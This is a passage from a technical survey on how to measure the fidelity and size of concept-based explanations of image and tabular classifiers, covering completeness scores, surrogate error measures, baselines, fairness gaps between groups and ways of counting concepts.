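Here a_r is the accuracy of random guessing. Subtracting it gives a score of 0 to concepts that are no better than guessing. In the experiments, g is a small neural network with 500 hidden units.

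For a model that is 80% accurate on ten equally common classes, guessing gives 10%. If the best g reaches 73%, completeness is (0.73 − 0.10) / (0.80 − 0.10) = 0.90. Both accuracies are measured against the true label, so the formula doesn't compare the reconstructed label with the model's. By the limits above, fidelity in this example could be anywhere from 53% to 93%. If completeness were exactly 1, g and the model would both be 80% accurate but could still disagree on up to 40% of cases. Completeness can exceed 1 if g corrects some of the model's mistakes, but each correction lowers fidelity.

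Yeh and colleagues' results leave the same uncertainty. They explained a classifier of film reviews with four concepts, two mostly negative and two mostly positive, and reported a completeness of 0.97. The classifier was about 90% accurate. If guessing gives 50%, the four concepts reach an accuracy of 0.5 + 0.97 × 0.4 = 88.8%, and the two-label limits put fidelity between 78.8% and 98.8%. Fidelity is probably near the top of that range, because the reconstructed activations pass through the model's own final layers, but it can't be determined from the completeness score.

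The remedy is to replace the true label with the model's output, as *An Axiomatic Approach to Model-Agnostic Concept Explanations* (Feng, Moshkovitz and colleagues, 2024) does. In its example of a loan model, whether a borrower later repays is irrelevant to how the borrower's profession affects the model's decision. With this change, the main term of the score becomes the highest fidelity that any g can reach.

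Feng and colleagues also show that with one yes-or-no concept and two possible outputs, this maximum can be calculated without training a surrogate. The best surrogate gives the model's most common output for inputs with the concept, and its most common output for inputs without it. If 30% of images contain stripes, and the model outputs "zebra" for 80% of those and 10% of the others, the best surrogate outputs "zebra" only for images with stripes. It matches the model on 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.9 = 87% of images.

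This corrected score still does not measure the fidelity of an explanation that people can use, because taking the maximum over g counts everything a neural network can extract from the concepts' numerical values, including leakage. ELUDE's surrogate is one particular weighted sum of attributes, whose output a reader can work out by hand.

### Matching the score of every class

Kumar and Ahuja (2026), in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, object to learned maps like g for this reason. If people need a neural network to get from the concepts to the output, the explanation has only moved the difficulty elsewhere. Their own measure, Surrogate Faithfulness (SURF), allows nothing but a weighted sum. It applies to methods that discover concepts automatically, as directions in the feature space. For each class i, the surrogate's score is

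ŷᵢ = Σₖ αᵢₖ Pₖ(z; Vᵢ)

where z is the list of activations before the final layer, Vᵢ is the set of directions that the method found for class i, Pₖ is the strength of the k-th direction in z, and αᵢₖ is the importance that the method assigned to it. SURF fits no weights of its own. The network's final layer can itself be written this way, apart from a constant, with one direction per class. A perfect result is therefore possible.

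SURF includes two error measures, both covering all C classes and averaged over N images:

score error = (1/NC) Σₓ Σᵢ |yᵢ − ŷᵢ|

probability error = (1/2N) Σₓ Σᵢ |pᵢ − p̂ᵢ|

The yᵢ are the model's class scores. The softmax function turns them into the probabilities pᵢ by raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the total. A probability error of 0 means the probabilities are identical, and 1 means the model and surrogate put all their probability on different classes. Kumar and Ahuja use both measures because class scores have no fixed scale and errors on unlikely classes are hard to see in the probabilities.

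They tested seven methods on a ResNet-50 classifier of 101 kinds of object, with five concepts per class:

| Method | How it finds concepts | Labels matched | Probability error | Score error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDISCO | singular value decomposition of the activations | 0.2% | 0.932 | 3.40 |
| ICE | non-negative parts that add up to the activations | 98.9% | 0.628 | 3.33 |
| CRAFT | as ICE, repeated to split concepts into sub-concepts | 90.6% | 0.878 | 3.19 |
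| C-SHAP | directions chosen for high completeness | 6.3% | 0.882 | 3.28 |
| MCD | groups of directions instead of single ones | 99.4% | 0.426 | 2.60 |
| HU-MCD | as MCD, but found on segments of images | 99.7% | 0.384 | 1.97 |
| Sparse autoencoder | a network that rebuilds activations from a few active directions | 99.2% | 0.195 | 1.04 |

ICE and the sparse autoencoder match the model's label about equally often, but ICE's probability error is three times as large. This can happen because the label depends only on which score is highest. Suppose the model gives "chair" a score of 7.5 for a photograph and each of the other 100 classes a score of 0, which makes the probability of "chair" 95%. A surrogate that halves every score still predicts "chair", but with a probability of only 30%, an error of 0.65. A surrogate that gave "chair" 75% would predict the same label with an error of 0.2.

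ICE's surrogate shrinks the scores and also ranks the 101 classes in an order almost unrelated to the model's, with a rank correlation of 0.093, where 1 means the same order. Kumar and Ahuja attribute such errors to most of these methods learning each class's concepts only from images of that class. ICE's chair concepts can describe a photograph of a chair well, but its piano concepts were never fitted to chairs, so they give the photograph a nearly meaningless piano score. The label is still right as long as such scores stay below the chair score.

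How much this matters depends on what the explanation is used for. Both scores need to be right to explain why the model chose "chair" over "sofa", but not just to predict the label.

The benchmark puts some methods at a disadvantage. For MCD, Kumar and Ahuja set the importances to the exact weights that turn its concepts into class scores. They kept CRAFT's own importances, which measure how much the output varies with each concept, and C-SHAP's are shares of a completeness score. Neither kind was designed as a weight in a sum. C-SHAP's 6.3% therefore means that adding up its concepts, weighted by their stated importance, rarely gives the model's label, though the concepts may still be informative.

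On another network, VGG11, ICE matched the model's top-scoring class more often than the sparse autoencoder did (93.7% against 62.4%), although its scores were further from the model's on average. ICE had the largest score error of the six methods tested (3.58), and the sparse autoencoder had the smallest (0.47).

### Rebuilding the activations

Many methods for discovering concepts, including ICE and ordinary sparse autoencoders, learn concepts without using the model's outputs. An encoder turns the activations z into concept values, a decoder turns those values back into activations ẑ, and the method minimizes the difference between z and ẑ. Researchers hope that the rest of the network will then give nearly the same output from ẑ as from z.

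Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees*, work out when this hope is justified. They define three errors, each a root mean square over the same distribution of inputs:

- The *reconstruction error* is the distance between z and ẑ.
- The *fidelity error* is the distance between the model's class scores h(z) and the scores h(ẑ) that the same remaining layers give for the rebuilt activations.
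- The *completeness error* is the smallest distance from the model's scores that any function of the concept values could achieve.

These errors form a chain:

completeness error ≤ fidelity error ≤ L × reconstruction error

The left-hand inequality holds because decoding the concepts and applying h is one of the functions over which the completeness error takes its minimum. The right-hand one requires h to be Lipschitz, which means that some finite number L satisfies

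‖h(z) − h(z′)‖ ≤ L ‖z − z′‖ for all z and z′

The Lipschitz condition means that h never magnifies a difference between two sets of activations by more than a factor of L. Setting z′ = ẑ, squaring both sides, averaging over inputs and taking the square root gives the result. Most common layers meet the condition, but the available values of L can be very large when h contains many layers. If h is only the final weighted sum, L is the largest factor by which the weight matrix can stretch a vector. Perfect reconstruction makes all three errors zero, even without the Lipschitz condition.

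Unlike Yeh and colleagues' score, the completeness error does not use true labels. But it allows any function from concepts to output, however complicated, so people may not be able to follow that function even when the error is near zero.

The chain guarantees that a small reconstruction error keeps the score error small, but a large reconstruction error does not always make the score error large. Kůr and colleagues measured the slack in the inequalities on a ResNet-50, using five types of encoder and decoder with 5, 25 or 50 concepts. Just before the final layer, the fidelity error was about a quarter of the bound, because most of the reconstruction error lay in directions that the final layer hardly uses. One stage earlier, where the activations still vary across the image, the fidelity error was about a tenth of the bound, because errors at different locations partly cancelled out. The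 left-hand inequality was much tighter, as functions trained specifically to predict the scores from the concepts reduced the error by at most about 9%.

### From score errors to labels

Kůr and colleagues' "fidelity error" is a distance between class scores, so it does not translate directly into a percentage of matching labels. Three invented cases, with scores for cat, dog and bird, show why:

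| Model's scores | Surrogate's scores | Distance | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1, 2.0, 0 | 2.0, 2.1, 0 | 0.14 | changes from cat to dog |
| 9, 1, 0 | 5, 2, 0 | 4.1 | stays cat |
| 9, 1, 0 | 19, 11, 10 | 17.3 | stays cat |

The smallest error is the only one that changes the label, because the model's top two scores were almost equal in that case. In the last row, the surrogate adds 10 to every score, which changes neither the label nor the probabilities.

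The missing quantity is the model's lead, the gap between its highest and second-highest scores. A surrogate overturns a lead most efficiently by lowering the top score and raising its rival by equal amounts, so the label cannot change if the lead is greater than √2 times the distance. Since the fidelity error is only an average, some inputs will have much larger distances than others. Allowing for that gives, for any threshold t,

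share of labels that differ ≤ (fidelity error / t)² + share of inputs with a lead of at most √2 t

With a fidelity error of 0.5 and t = 2, the first term is 6.25%. If 5% of inputs have a lead of 2.83 or less, at least 88.75% of labels must match. If half of the inputs have a lead that small, the guarantee falls to 43.75%, even though the fidelity error is the same.

In practice, rebuilding a model's activations from concepts can change the label it predicts. Bhusal, Rampazzi and colleagues (2025), in *FACE*, took images that a ResNet-34 had classified correctly, rebuilt their activations from concepts, and passed the result through the final layer. With CRAFT's concepts, only 40% of the images of trains kept their label. Accuracy and fidelity are equal here because the network had classified every image correctly.

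Their own method, FACE, adds a penalty during learning for the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the output probabilities before and after reconstruction. This divergence, KL, is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical. In the same test, FACE kept every label. A standard result called Pinsker's inequality explains why the penalty helps:

Σᵢ |pᵢ − p̂ᵢ| ≤ √(2 KL)

For an image with a divergence of 0.02, the probabilities differ by at most 0.2 in total, so the label will match if the model's highest probability exceeds its second highest by more than 0.2.

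## What a percentage should be compared with

ELUDE's attributes explain 46.2% of the outputs of the 16-class scene model. To judge that figure, readers need to know what percentage a surrogate that ignored the photographs would match, and the highest percentage any explanation could match. If these were 6% and 50%, then 46.2% would be close to the best possible result, but if they were 45% and 100%, the attributes would do barely better than ignoring the photographs.

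### The floor: one answer for every input

A surrogate can ignore its input and always output the label that the model gives most often. Its fidelity is then that label's share of the model's outputs, which is the *floor*. The floor is at least 50% with two labels and at least 6.25% with 16, and it is often much higher. Balagopalan and colleagues list the share of the most common output for models trained on four datasets about people:

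| What the model predicts | Logistic regression | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Income above $50,000 | 81% | 80% |
| Passing the bar exam | 75% | 88% |
| Death in intensive care | 96% | 92% |
| Reoffending | 65% | 62% |

For the first of the two intensive-care models, the rule "every patient survives" has a fidelity of 96%, so a real explanation can add at most four percentage points. In another test, the researchers kept only the features of the bar-exam data that carried no information about race. Every model then gave all students the same label, so the explanations matched the models perfectly but had no content.

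*DeforestVis* (2023), which presents a tool that explains models with one-test decision trees, also lists imbalanced data as a weakness of such fidelity scores. One alternative is AUROC, the probability that the surrogate scores a random input from one of the model's two classes above a random input from the other. A constant answer has an AUROC of 50%, however unequal the classes are. A small decision tree fitted to the intensive-care neural network had an AUROC of only 73.4%, although a constant answer matches 92% of that network's labels.

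Another option is to keep the match count and rescale it:

rescaled score = (fidelity − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The *ceiling* is the highest fidelity that an explanation of the permitted form can reach. A score of 0 means the explanation does no better than a constant answer, and a score of 1 means it reaches the ceiling.

ELUDE's published results do not include a floor for the 16-class model, but they do limit it. The attribute-only explanation recovers 99.0% of the model's "home/hotel" outputs, and these matches alone cannot exceed the total of 46.2%. So "home/hotel" makes up at most 46.7% of the outputs. If it is the most common label, which is likely, the floor is somewhere below that. The table uses three assumed floors and two ceilings, the 78.0% that Ramaswamy and colleagues measured and a perfect 100%:

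| Assumed floor | Attributes only (46.2%), ceiling 78% | Attributes only, ceiling 100% | With 8 hidden dimensions (75%), ceiling 78% | With 8 hidden dimensions, ceiling 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.45 | 0.33 | 0.95 | 0.69 |
| 30% | 0.34 | 0.23 | 0.94 | 0.64 |
| 40% | 0.16 | 0.10 | 0.92 | 0.58 |

The floor matters most for the weaker explanation. With a floor of 40%, the attributes achieve very little. The ceiling matters more for the stronger explanation. Depending on the ceiling, eight hidden dimensions either nearly complete the explanation or leave about a third of the distance from floor to ceiling uncovered.

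### The ceiling: a refitted final layer

The 78.0% is the fidelity of a linear layer refitted on the ADE20k images. Ramaswamy and colleagues call it an upper bound, arguing that using images unlike a model's training data limits how much of the model anyone can explain.

This would be a true upper bound if training had found the best possible linear layer, but it probably did not. For the full 365-class model, an unrestricted fit could copy the model's own final layer, which gives the model's output on every image from any dataset, so the best possible linear layer would score 100%.

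*Overlooked factors in concept-based explanations* shows how far a refitted layer can fall short of this. The researchers reset the final layer of the 365-class model and retrained it on the model's own outputs. It matched 75.7% of them on ADE20k and 63.7% on Pascal, another collection of labelled photographs. The paper calls these figures a "strict upper bound", but the original layer would have scored 100% on both. The shortfall comes from the fitting, since the new layer has 512 × 365 = 186,880 weights and the Pascal training set has about 6,000 images. The same test on the bird bottleneck model, with images much closer to its training data, gave 89.3%.

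The 16-class case is less clear. If the model's group label is the group of its highest-scoring scene, that label depends on the largest of many linear scores, which a single linear score per group may not reproduce. The true ceiling for a linear layer is then somewhere between 78.0% and 100%.

The refitted layer is still a useful comparison, because it learns from the same images as the explanation and has much richer inputs. It misses 22.0% of the outputs and the attributes miss 53.8%, so roughly 32 points of the attributes' shortfall come from using attributes instead of features. The rest could be due to the fitting. But an explanation with fewer weights to learn could in principle beat the refitted layer and get a rescaled score above 1.

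The ceiling is easier to estimate for a short list of yes-or-no attributes. Any rule that uses only those attributes must give the same label to two images with the same attribute values. The best rule therefore gives each combination of values the model's most common label for it. The six attributes of the indoor–outdoor explanation have 64 combinations, so the 3,947 test images average about 62 per combination, enough for a reasonable estimate. The 29 attributes of the 16-class explanation have over 500 million combinations, so most images would be the only one with their combination.

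### One average over many classes

An overall percentage can also hide large differences between classes. For the 16-class model, Ramaswamy and colleagues report the true positive rate for each scene group, meaning the share of the model's outputs with that label that the attribute-only explanation recovers:

| Scene group | Outputs recovered |
|---|---|
| Home/hotel | 99.0% |
| Commercial buildings/towns | 93.5% |
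| Water/ice/snow | 60.6% |
| Forest/field/jungle | 40.2% |
| Workplace | 14.2% |
| Shopping/dining | 12.4% |
| Cultural/historical | 6.5% |
| Cabins/gardens/farms | 4.7% |
| Outdoor transport | 3.2% |
| Indoor transport, indoor sports/leisure, indoor cultural, mountains/desert/sky, outdoor man-made, outdoor fields/parks, industrial/construction | 0.0% each |

The explanation never recovers the model's label for seven of the 16 groups. If every group counts equally, the average is 20.9% instead of 46.2%. Always giving the same label would score 6.25% on this average, since it recovers all of one group and none of the others.

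Ramaswamy and colleagues suggest that the results are uneven because ADE20k has more images of homes and hotels than of most other scenes. The penalty on weights probably makes the results more uneven. The penalty is the same for every group, but a weight for a rare group improves the match on only a few images, so the fit drops it first. "Indoor sports/leisure" has only one non-zero weight, a negative one for sky. No concept raises the score for this group, so a photograph of a gym will probably get the label of a more common indoor group. This may partly explain the 99.0% for "home/hotel", because a surrogate that overuses a label will give it to nearly all the images that the model labels that way.

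The 365-class model shows the same pattern. It gives 121 scene labels to more than 25 ADE20k images each, and the attribute-only explanation never predicts 46 of these 121. The explanation recovers more than 80% of the model's outputs for only eight labels, including bedroom, kitchen, bathroom and highway, which have distinctive and commonly annotated objects.

Easy comparisons can also inflate the score for a single class. *AtomEx* (2026) uses a scorecard with whole-number points to explain how a vision transformer, a type of image classifier, recognises a class. The scorecard and the transformer agree on whether an image belongs to the class for 99% of images, but most of the images outside the class are unrelated to it. When the images come from closely related classes, a harder test, the transformer accepts only 1.4% of them on average, while the scorecard accepts many more. The scorecard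 tends to do worse on classes that the transformer itself separates less well from related ones (a rank correlation of −0.78). The 99% agreement is therefore weak evidence that the scorecard explains why the transformer chose one breed of dog over another.

### Gaps between groups of people

When the inputs describe people, average fidelity can hide poor explanations for some groups. Balagopalan and colleagues measured the largest amount by which any group's fidelity falls below the overall figure, and the average difference in fidelity between pairs of groups. They did not give the protected attribute, such as race or sex, to the models or the explanations.

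The largest gaps came from LIME's local explanations of neural networks. On the bar-exam data, fidelity for the worst-off of five racial groups was 21.4 points below average. On the income data, fidelity differed by 20.6 points between the sexes. The gaps for logistic regression models were at most 2.4 points, probably because LIME's surrogates are also linear.

Differences in floors can produce such gaps. If a surrogate gives everyone the same label, its fidelity gap between two groups equals the difference in how often the model gives them that label. For the income network, a constant answer would have had a gap of 16.1 points between the sexes, compared with LIME's 20.6. Two global surrogates for the same network had gaps of 2.4 and 3.4 points, so LIME's gap was avoidable. The sex with lower fidelity was also the majority. With two groups, one group's shortfall from the average equals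 the gap multiplied by the other group's share. The shortfall was 6.9 points, a third of the gap, so the sex with lower fidelity made up about two thirds of the people.

Unequal fidelity can mislead people who use an explanation to check a model for discrimination. Suppose a model approves loans for 50% of men and 30% of women, and the surrogate agrees with it on everyone except one woman in ten, whom the surrogate approves and the model rejects. With equal numbers of men and women, fidelity is 95%, but the surrogate approves 40% of women, so the gap in approval rates appears to be 10 points instead of 20. Balagopalan and colleagues prove that a surrogate misstates this gap by the difference between the groups' average errors. These errors have a sign, so wrongful approvals and wrongful rejections within a group cancel out. The surrogate can therefore misstate the gap even when fidelity is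 equal for both groups, if its errors favour one group and harm the other.

The practical harm is less certain. In a simulation of law-school admissions, Balagopalan and colleagues found that fidelity gaps could cause over 200 wrong decisions among 60,000 applicants. That result depends heavily on their assumption, based partly on an earlier study of a different task, that a poor explanation changes an admissions officer's chance of a correct decision by about three percentage points.

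Mhasawade, Rahman and colleagues (2024) later looked for the causes of fidelity gaps between groups in *Understanding Disparities in Post Hoc Machine Learning Explanation*, using simulated data in which they could change one condition at a time. LIME's gaps grew when the training data covered less of the disadvantaged group's range, when the link between inputs and outcome differed between groups, and when the model lacked a relevant variable. The effects were stronger for neural networks than for linear models.

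Dhaini, Erdogan and colleagues (2025), in *Gender Bias in Explainability*, extended the question to language models. They tested six methods that score the importance of each word, on five models, and found statistically significant gender differences in 72.4% of 5,040 combinations of dataset, model, method, measure and run. One of their measures is how far the model's probability falls when the important words are removed; none counts matching outputs. The differences were most common on two datasets where the task was to identify the gender in a sentence. Gender is the label in those datasets, so the results cannot separate a gap between groups from an ordinary gap between classes. Differences also appeared, less often, on data about reoffending, where gender and label are separate.

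Explanations written by language models can have a similar problem. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) reports that their faithfulness differs between groups because certain input values trigger errors. Group membership itself doesn't cause these errors, but the values are more common in some groups than in others.

### Two probe datasets, two explanations

The choice of probe images affects the explanation as well as its score. *Overlooked factors in concept-based explanations* compares explanations of one scene classifier fitted on ADE20k and on Pascal. With the same kind of sparse weighted sum that ELUDE uses for its attributes, the most important concepts were:

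| Scene | From ADE20k | From Pascal |
|---|---|---|
| Hockey arena | grandstand, goal, ice rink, scoreboard | plaything, road |
| Corn field | field, plant, sky, streetlight | tire, sky, dog, water, signboard |
| Bedroom | bed, cup, tapestry, lamp, blind | bed, frame, wood, sofa, bedclothes |

The researchers got similar results with two other methods. One names each unit of the network after the concept that activates it most. About half of the 123 units got very different names depending on the dataset. For example, one was a "pool table" unit with ADE20k and a "horse" unit with Pascal. The other method finds a direction in the feature space for each concept. For 32 concepts common in both datasets, the average cosine similarity between the two directions was 0.078, where 1 means the same direction. Two random directions in a space of 512 features typically have a cosine similarity about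 0.04 away from 0, so the agreement was barely better than chance, even though each direction detected its concept well on its own dataset.

The datasets contain very different photographs. Dogs appear in 12.0% of Pascal images and 0.5% of ADE20k images, and Pascal's bedroom images are often close-ups of a person or an animal asleep on a bed. A weight fitted on one of these datasets partly reflects which things appear together in it. The paper therefore recommends probe images that resemble the model's training data. This advice is sensible but hard to apply, because few datasets have concept labels.

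Two explanations with different weights can have similar fidelity. Burger (2026), in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, fitted local surrogates to a model of census data and varied how the nearby examples were sampled. Shuffling the features of these examples changed the most important feature in 16% to 20% of cases, compared with 8% for a fresh sample drawn in the same way. The surrogates' average disagreement with the model hardly changed.

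### Skill against a reference predictor

Burger's paper also proposes a score with a built-in floor, for surrogates that output a probability. Let f(x) be the model's probability for an input x, g(x) the surrogate's, and μ the distribution of inputs on which to compare them. The disagreement is

D(g, f) = average of (g(x) − f(x))² over inputs drawn from μ

*Target-model skill* compares this with the disagreement of a reference predictor r on the same inputs:

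skill = 1 − D(g, f) / D(r, f)

This is R² with a reference the researcher chooses instead of the constant average, so 0 means no better than the reference and a negative score means worse. If all the outputs are yes-or-no labels coded 1 and 0, the squared difference is 1 for a mismatch and 0 for a match, so D is 1 − fidelity. With the model's most common label as the reference, the formula becomes (fidelity − floor) / (1 − floor), which is the rescaled score with a ceiling of 100%.

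Burger trained a small neural network to separate two interlocking crescents of points, and chose 50 places where the network's probability was close to 50%. Around each place, Burger fitted a logistic surrogate to 3,000 random points and tested it on 4,500 others. Burger compared the surrogate with a constant prediction, the network's average probability over the fitting points.

| Distance from the place explained | Share of test points | Disagreement D | Skill |
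|---|---|---|---|
| Under 0.3 | 4.3% | 0.109 | 0.26 |
| 0.3 to 0.7 | 17.4% | 0.084 | 0.58 |
| Over 0.7 | 78.3% | 0.044 | 0.79 |
| All points | 100% | 0.054 | 0.74 |

The overall disagreement is the average of the three regions, weighted by their share of test points, so the distant points dominate it. Near the place the surrogate was supposed to explain, the disagreement was twice as large, and the surrogate was only slightly better than a constant. At the place itself, the surrogate's probability was off by 0.19 on average, so where the network gave 50%, the surrogate typically gave about 31% or 69%.

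The experiment was a hard test for a local surrogate. All 50 places were on the boundary between the classes, where the network's output changes fastest. The random points also had a standard deviation of 1 in each direction, and the crescents are only about three units wide, so each "local" surrogate was fitted to much of the dataset. A tighter neighbourhood would probably have narrowed the difference. But users of LIME also have to choose a neighbourhood, and they can't tell from a single overall score whether the one they chose is too wide.

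Some of the sampled points may be impossible inputs. When Burger added random noise to five numerical features of census records, about 73% of the results broke a physical constraint, mostly because capital gains or losses became negative. This is close to the 75% expected for a person with no gains and no losses, since each of the two values has an even chance of turning negative. A fidelity score computed on such points mostly measures how well the explanation matches the model on impossible inputs.

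### How much a score varies by chance

A fidelity score is a proportion, so it has the usual margin of error for a proportion. For a fidelity p measured on n independently drawn images, the 95% margin is approximately

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

For the indoor–outdoor explanation, p is 0.957 and n is 3,947, so the margin is 1.96 × √(0.957 × 0.043 / 3,947) = 0.0063, or about 0.6 points. The fidelity on all images of the same kind is therefore probably between 95.1% and 96.3%. The margin for the 46.2% figure is 1.6 points.

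Comparing two surrogates on the same images requires a different calculation, because only images where exactly one of them matches the model affect the difference. The indoor–outdoor explanation misses about 170 of the 3,947 images and the refitted layer misses about 91, so there are at most about 261 such images. The margin of error on the 2.0-point difference is therefore at most 0.8 points, and chance is unlikely to explain the difference.

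Small groups have much wider margins, about 10 points for a group of 50 people with a fidelity of 85%. A score for the worst-off group also tends to exaggerate the gap, because the group that comes last was often unlucky in the sample. At 0%, the formula wrongly gives a margin of zero. If an explanation recovers none of 25 outputs with some label, its true rate for that label could still be as high as 11%.

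These margins cover only the random variation from sampling images within one collection. Changing the collection has a much larger effect. The refitted final layer of the 365-class model scored 12 points lower on Pascal than on ADE20k.

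## How to count what an explanation uses, and how much people can handle

Fidelity has a standard formula, but papers count concepts in several ways. An explanation with "five concepts" may use five in total, or five for each class, which can add up to thousands. Most counts also weight a named attribute and a hidden dimension equally, and exclude whatever turns the concepts into an output.

### One table of weights, four counts

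An invented surrogate chooses among three scene labels using yes-or-no concepts:

| Concept | Bedroom | Kitchen | Street |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bed | 3 | −1 | 0 |
| Lamp | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Sink | −1 | 3 | 0 |
| Sky | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Car | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Boat | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Six concepts are available, and all except "boat" have a non-zero weight in at least one score, which leaves five. The bedroom score uses three concepts and the other two scores use two each, an average of about 2.3 per label. In a photograph of a bed and a lamp, only two concepts contribute to any score. The explanation therefore uses six, five, about 2.3 or two concepts, depending on how they are counted.

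ELUDE's figures are totals of the second kind. Its 16-class explanation uses 29 of the 112 available attributes, although the score for "indoor sports/leisure" uses only one. The per-class average has become common in work on concept bottleneck models, where Srivastava, Yan and Weng (2024), in *VLG-CBM*, named it the *number of effective concepts* (NEC). For C classes, with wᵢⱼ as the weight of concept j for class i,

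NEC = (1/C) Σᵢ Σⱼ 1[wᵢⱼ ≠ 0]

Srivastava and colleagues compare models by their accuracy when NEC is 5. They chose this limit so that users could easily inspect every concept behind a decision, and because with enough concepts, even random ones can give high accuracy. To reach an NEC of 5, they start with a strong penalty on the weights and relax the penalty until the average number of concepts per class is close to 5, then set the smallest weights to zero until the average is exactly 5. A few classes still use noticeably more.

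NEC does not measure how many different concepts a model uses across all classes. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (2026) reports that its own model, at an NEC of 5, has 253 concepts with non-zero weights on a dataset of 200 bird species, and 2,343 on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. LM4CV, an earlier method, connects every concept to every class, so its NEC equals its total number of concepts. To give it an NEC of 5, Srivastava and colleagues had to cut it to five concepts for all 200 birds. Its accuracy was 3.6%, compared with 60.4% for their own model, which could use a different five for each species. Five yes-or-no concepts have only 32 combinations. LM4CV's concepts take continuous values, but five are still very few for separating 200 species, so some of the accuracy gap comes from how NEC counts concepts.

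Later papers have adopted NEC and tried to fix its flaws. *Flexible Concept Bottleneck Model* (2025) holds it near 30 for almost every model in its comparisons. *Hyperbolic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) points out that two models with the same NEC can differ in how many concepts are active in a given image. The paper therefore limits a competing model to its strongest concepts for each image, so that both models have the same number active on average. The competing model's accuracy fell, so sparser activity alone did not explain the other model's advantage.

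*Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* counts concepts per decision instead of per class. It multiplies each weight by the concept's value in the image, then counts how many concepts are needed, on average, to cover a set share of a prediction. When the share is 100%, the result equals NEC. At 95%, an average of five concepts per decision lets the model use 271 concepts on the birds and 2,572 on ImageNet, slightly more than an NEC of 5 allows. *AnyBottle* (2026) uses more concepts for hard images than for easy ones.

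The right count depends on what the reader wants to do. In the invented table, three weights are enough to see what counts towards "bedroom", but working out the surrogate's output for a new photograph means comparing all three labels, which takes five concepts and seven weights. Reporting both the total and the per-class average covers both uses, but many papers report neither. *CBM-Bench* (Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues, 2026), a set of tests for concept bottleneck models, notes that existing evaluations often ignore the size of the concept set.

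### Lists cut short for display

Another common practice is to let a model use as many concepts as it likes, but show only the five that contributed most. Srivastava and colleagues tested this on the bird dataset. For each class they kept the five largest weights, set the rest to zero, and counted how often the model's output changed. The share that stayed the same is the fidelity of the five-concept list to the full model:

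| Model | Outputs changed | Fidelity of the shortened version |
|---|---|---|
| VLG-CBM, trained to an NEC of 5 | 0.12% | 99.88% |
| LF-CBM | 49.21% | 50.79% |
| LaBo | 81.40% | 18.60% |
| LM4CV | 98.34% | 1.66% |

A model with about five weights per class loses very little when cut to five, so the first row was almost certain to look good and is less informative than the other three. A user who reads LaBo's top five concepts may believe they explain the decision, but in most cases those five alone would have led to a different bird. In one example, LaBo's five largest contributions were 0.02 each, and the remaining concepts together added 41.25.

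The length of the displayed list is therefore a valid count only if the fidelity figure comes from that same shortened list. This also applies to post-hoc explanations, where it is easy to report the fidelity of the full weighted sum but show only its largest terms.

### What a hidden dimension costs

ELUDE rightly reports attributes and hidden dimensions separately, because readers already know what an attribute like "bed" means but have to guess what a hidden dimension means.

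A direction can also mix several themes, so more hidden dimensions can be easier to read than fewer, even though a simple count would suggest the opposite. For example, ELUDE's hidden dimensions were easier to read at rank 4 than at ranks 1 and 2.

Another difficulty is that the individual dimensions are arbitrary. Suppose an explanation has two hidden values, h₁ for castle-like buildings and h₂ for people eating, and the score for "historical site" includes 2 × h₁. The same explanation can use s = h₁ + h₂ and d = h₁ − h₂ instead, and include s + d in the score. For a photograph with h₁ = 3 and h₂ = 1, the first version adds 2 × 3 = 6, and the second adds 4 + 2 = 6. The two versions agree on every image, but s is high for both castles and meals, so a researcher looking at its top images might find no theme.

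In terms of ELUDE's tables U and V, for any invertible r × r matrix R,

(RU)ᵀ (Rᵀ)⁻¹V = UᵀRᵀ(Rᵀ)⁻¹V = UᵀV

so replacing U with RU and V with (Rᵀ)⁻¹V leaves every output unchanged. The rank is well defined, but the r directions are one choice among infinitely many, and the fit to the model's outputs gives no reason to prefer the readable ones. Named attributes do not have this problem, because people fixed them before the fit. Methods that push most of the values to zero, as sparse autoencoders do, reduce the freedom, since most mixtures of sparse values are less sparse.

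The concept-discovery method MCD counts a subspace as one concept. If each subspace had ten dimensions, its five concepts per class would use 50 directions, compared with five for a method such as ICE, which counts each direction as a concept. Kumar and Ahuja attribute the lower errors of MCD and its successor HU-MCD partly to these larger units. A subspace can represent a single idea, since a property such as colour takes several numbers to specify. But comparing methods at equal numbers of concepts favours the one with the largest concepts, and also reporting the number of directions would show this advantage.

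### Description length as a common unit

Attributes, directions and subspaces all carry information, so we can compare them by counting bits. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, apply this idea to sparse autoencoders. They imagine sending a network's activations to a friend who must rebuild them to within a set error. The message contains the concept values for each input and a decoder that turns those values back into activations. Its total length in bits is the *description length*, and among explanations with the same error, the one with the shortest description length is best.

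If L₀ of the D concepts are active for an input, and each active value takes B bits, the first part needs at most about

L₀ × (B + log₂ D)

bits per input. The log₂ D term is the cost of specifying which concept is active. Making the dictionary larger usually lowers L₀ but raises log₂ D, so there is a best size between the extremes. Ayonrinde and colleagues illustrate this with GPT-2, a small language model, using 7 bits for each value:

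| Way of sending the activations | L₀ | D | Bits per word or word piece, as published | Bits by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | 65 | 25,000 | 1,405 | 1,405 |
| All 768 activations, no dictionary | 768 | – | 5,376 | 5,376 |
| A separate entry for every possible text | 1 | 50,257¹²⁸ | 13,993 | 2,006 |

The published figure for the last row, 13,993, appears to be a mistake. Here log₂ D is about 1,999, so the formula gives 7 + 1,999, but 13,993 is 7 × 1,999. With the corrected figure, the autoencoder still has the shortest message, but by a much smaller margin, and it recovers only 93% of the variation in the activations while the other two recover everything. The last option is unworkable because its decoder would need an entry for every possible text of 128 pieces. Ayonrinde and colleagues leave the decoder out of these sums because its size is fixed and so becomes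 negligible when the dataset is large. But the decoder matters to a human reader, for whom most of the work is learning what 25,000 concepts mean.

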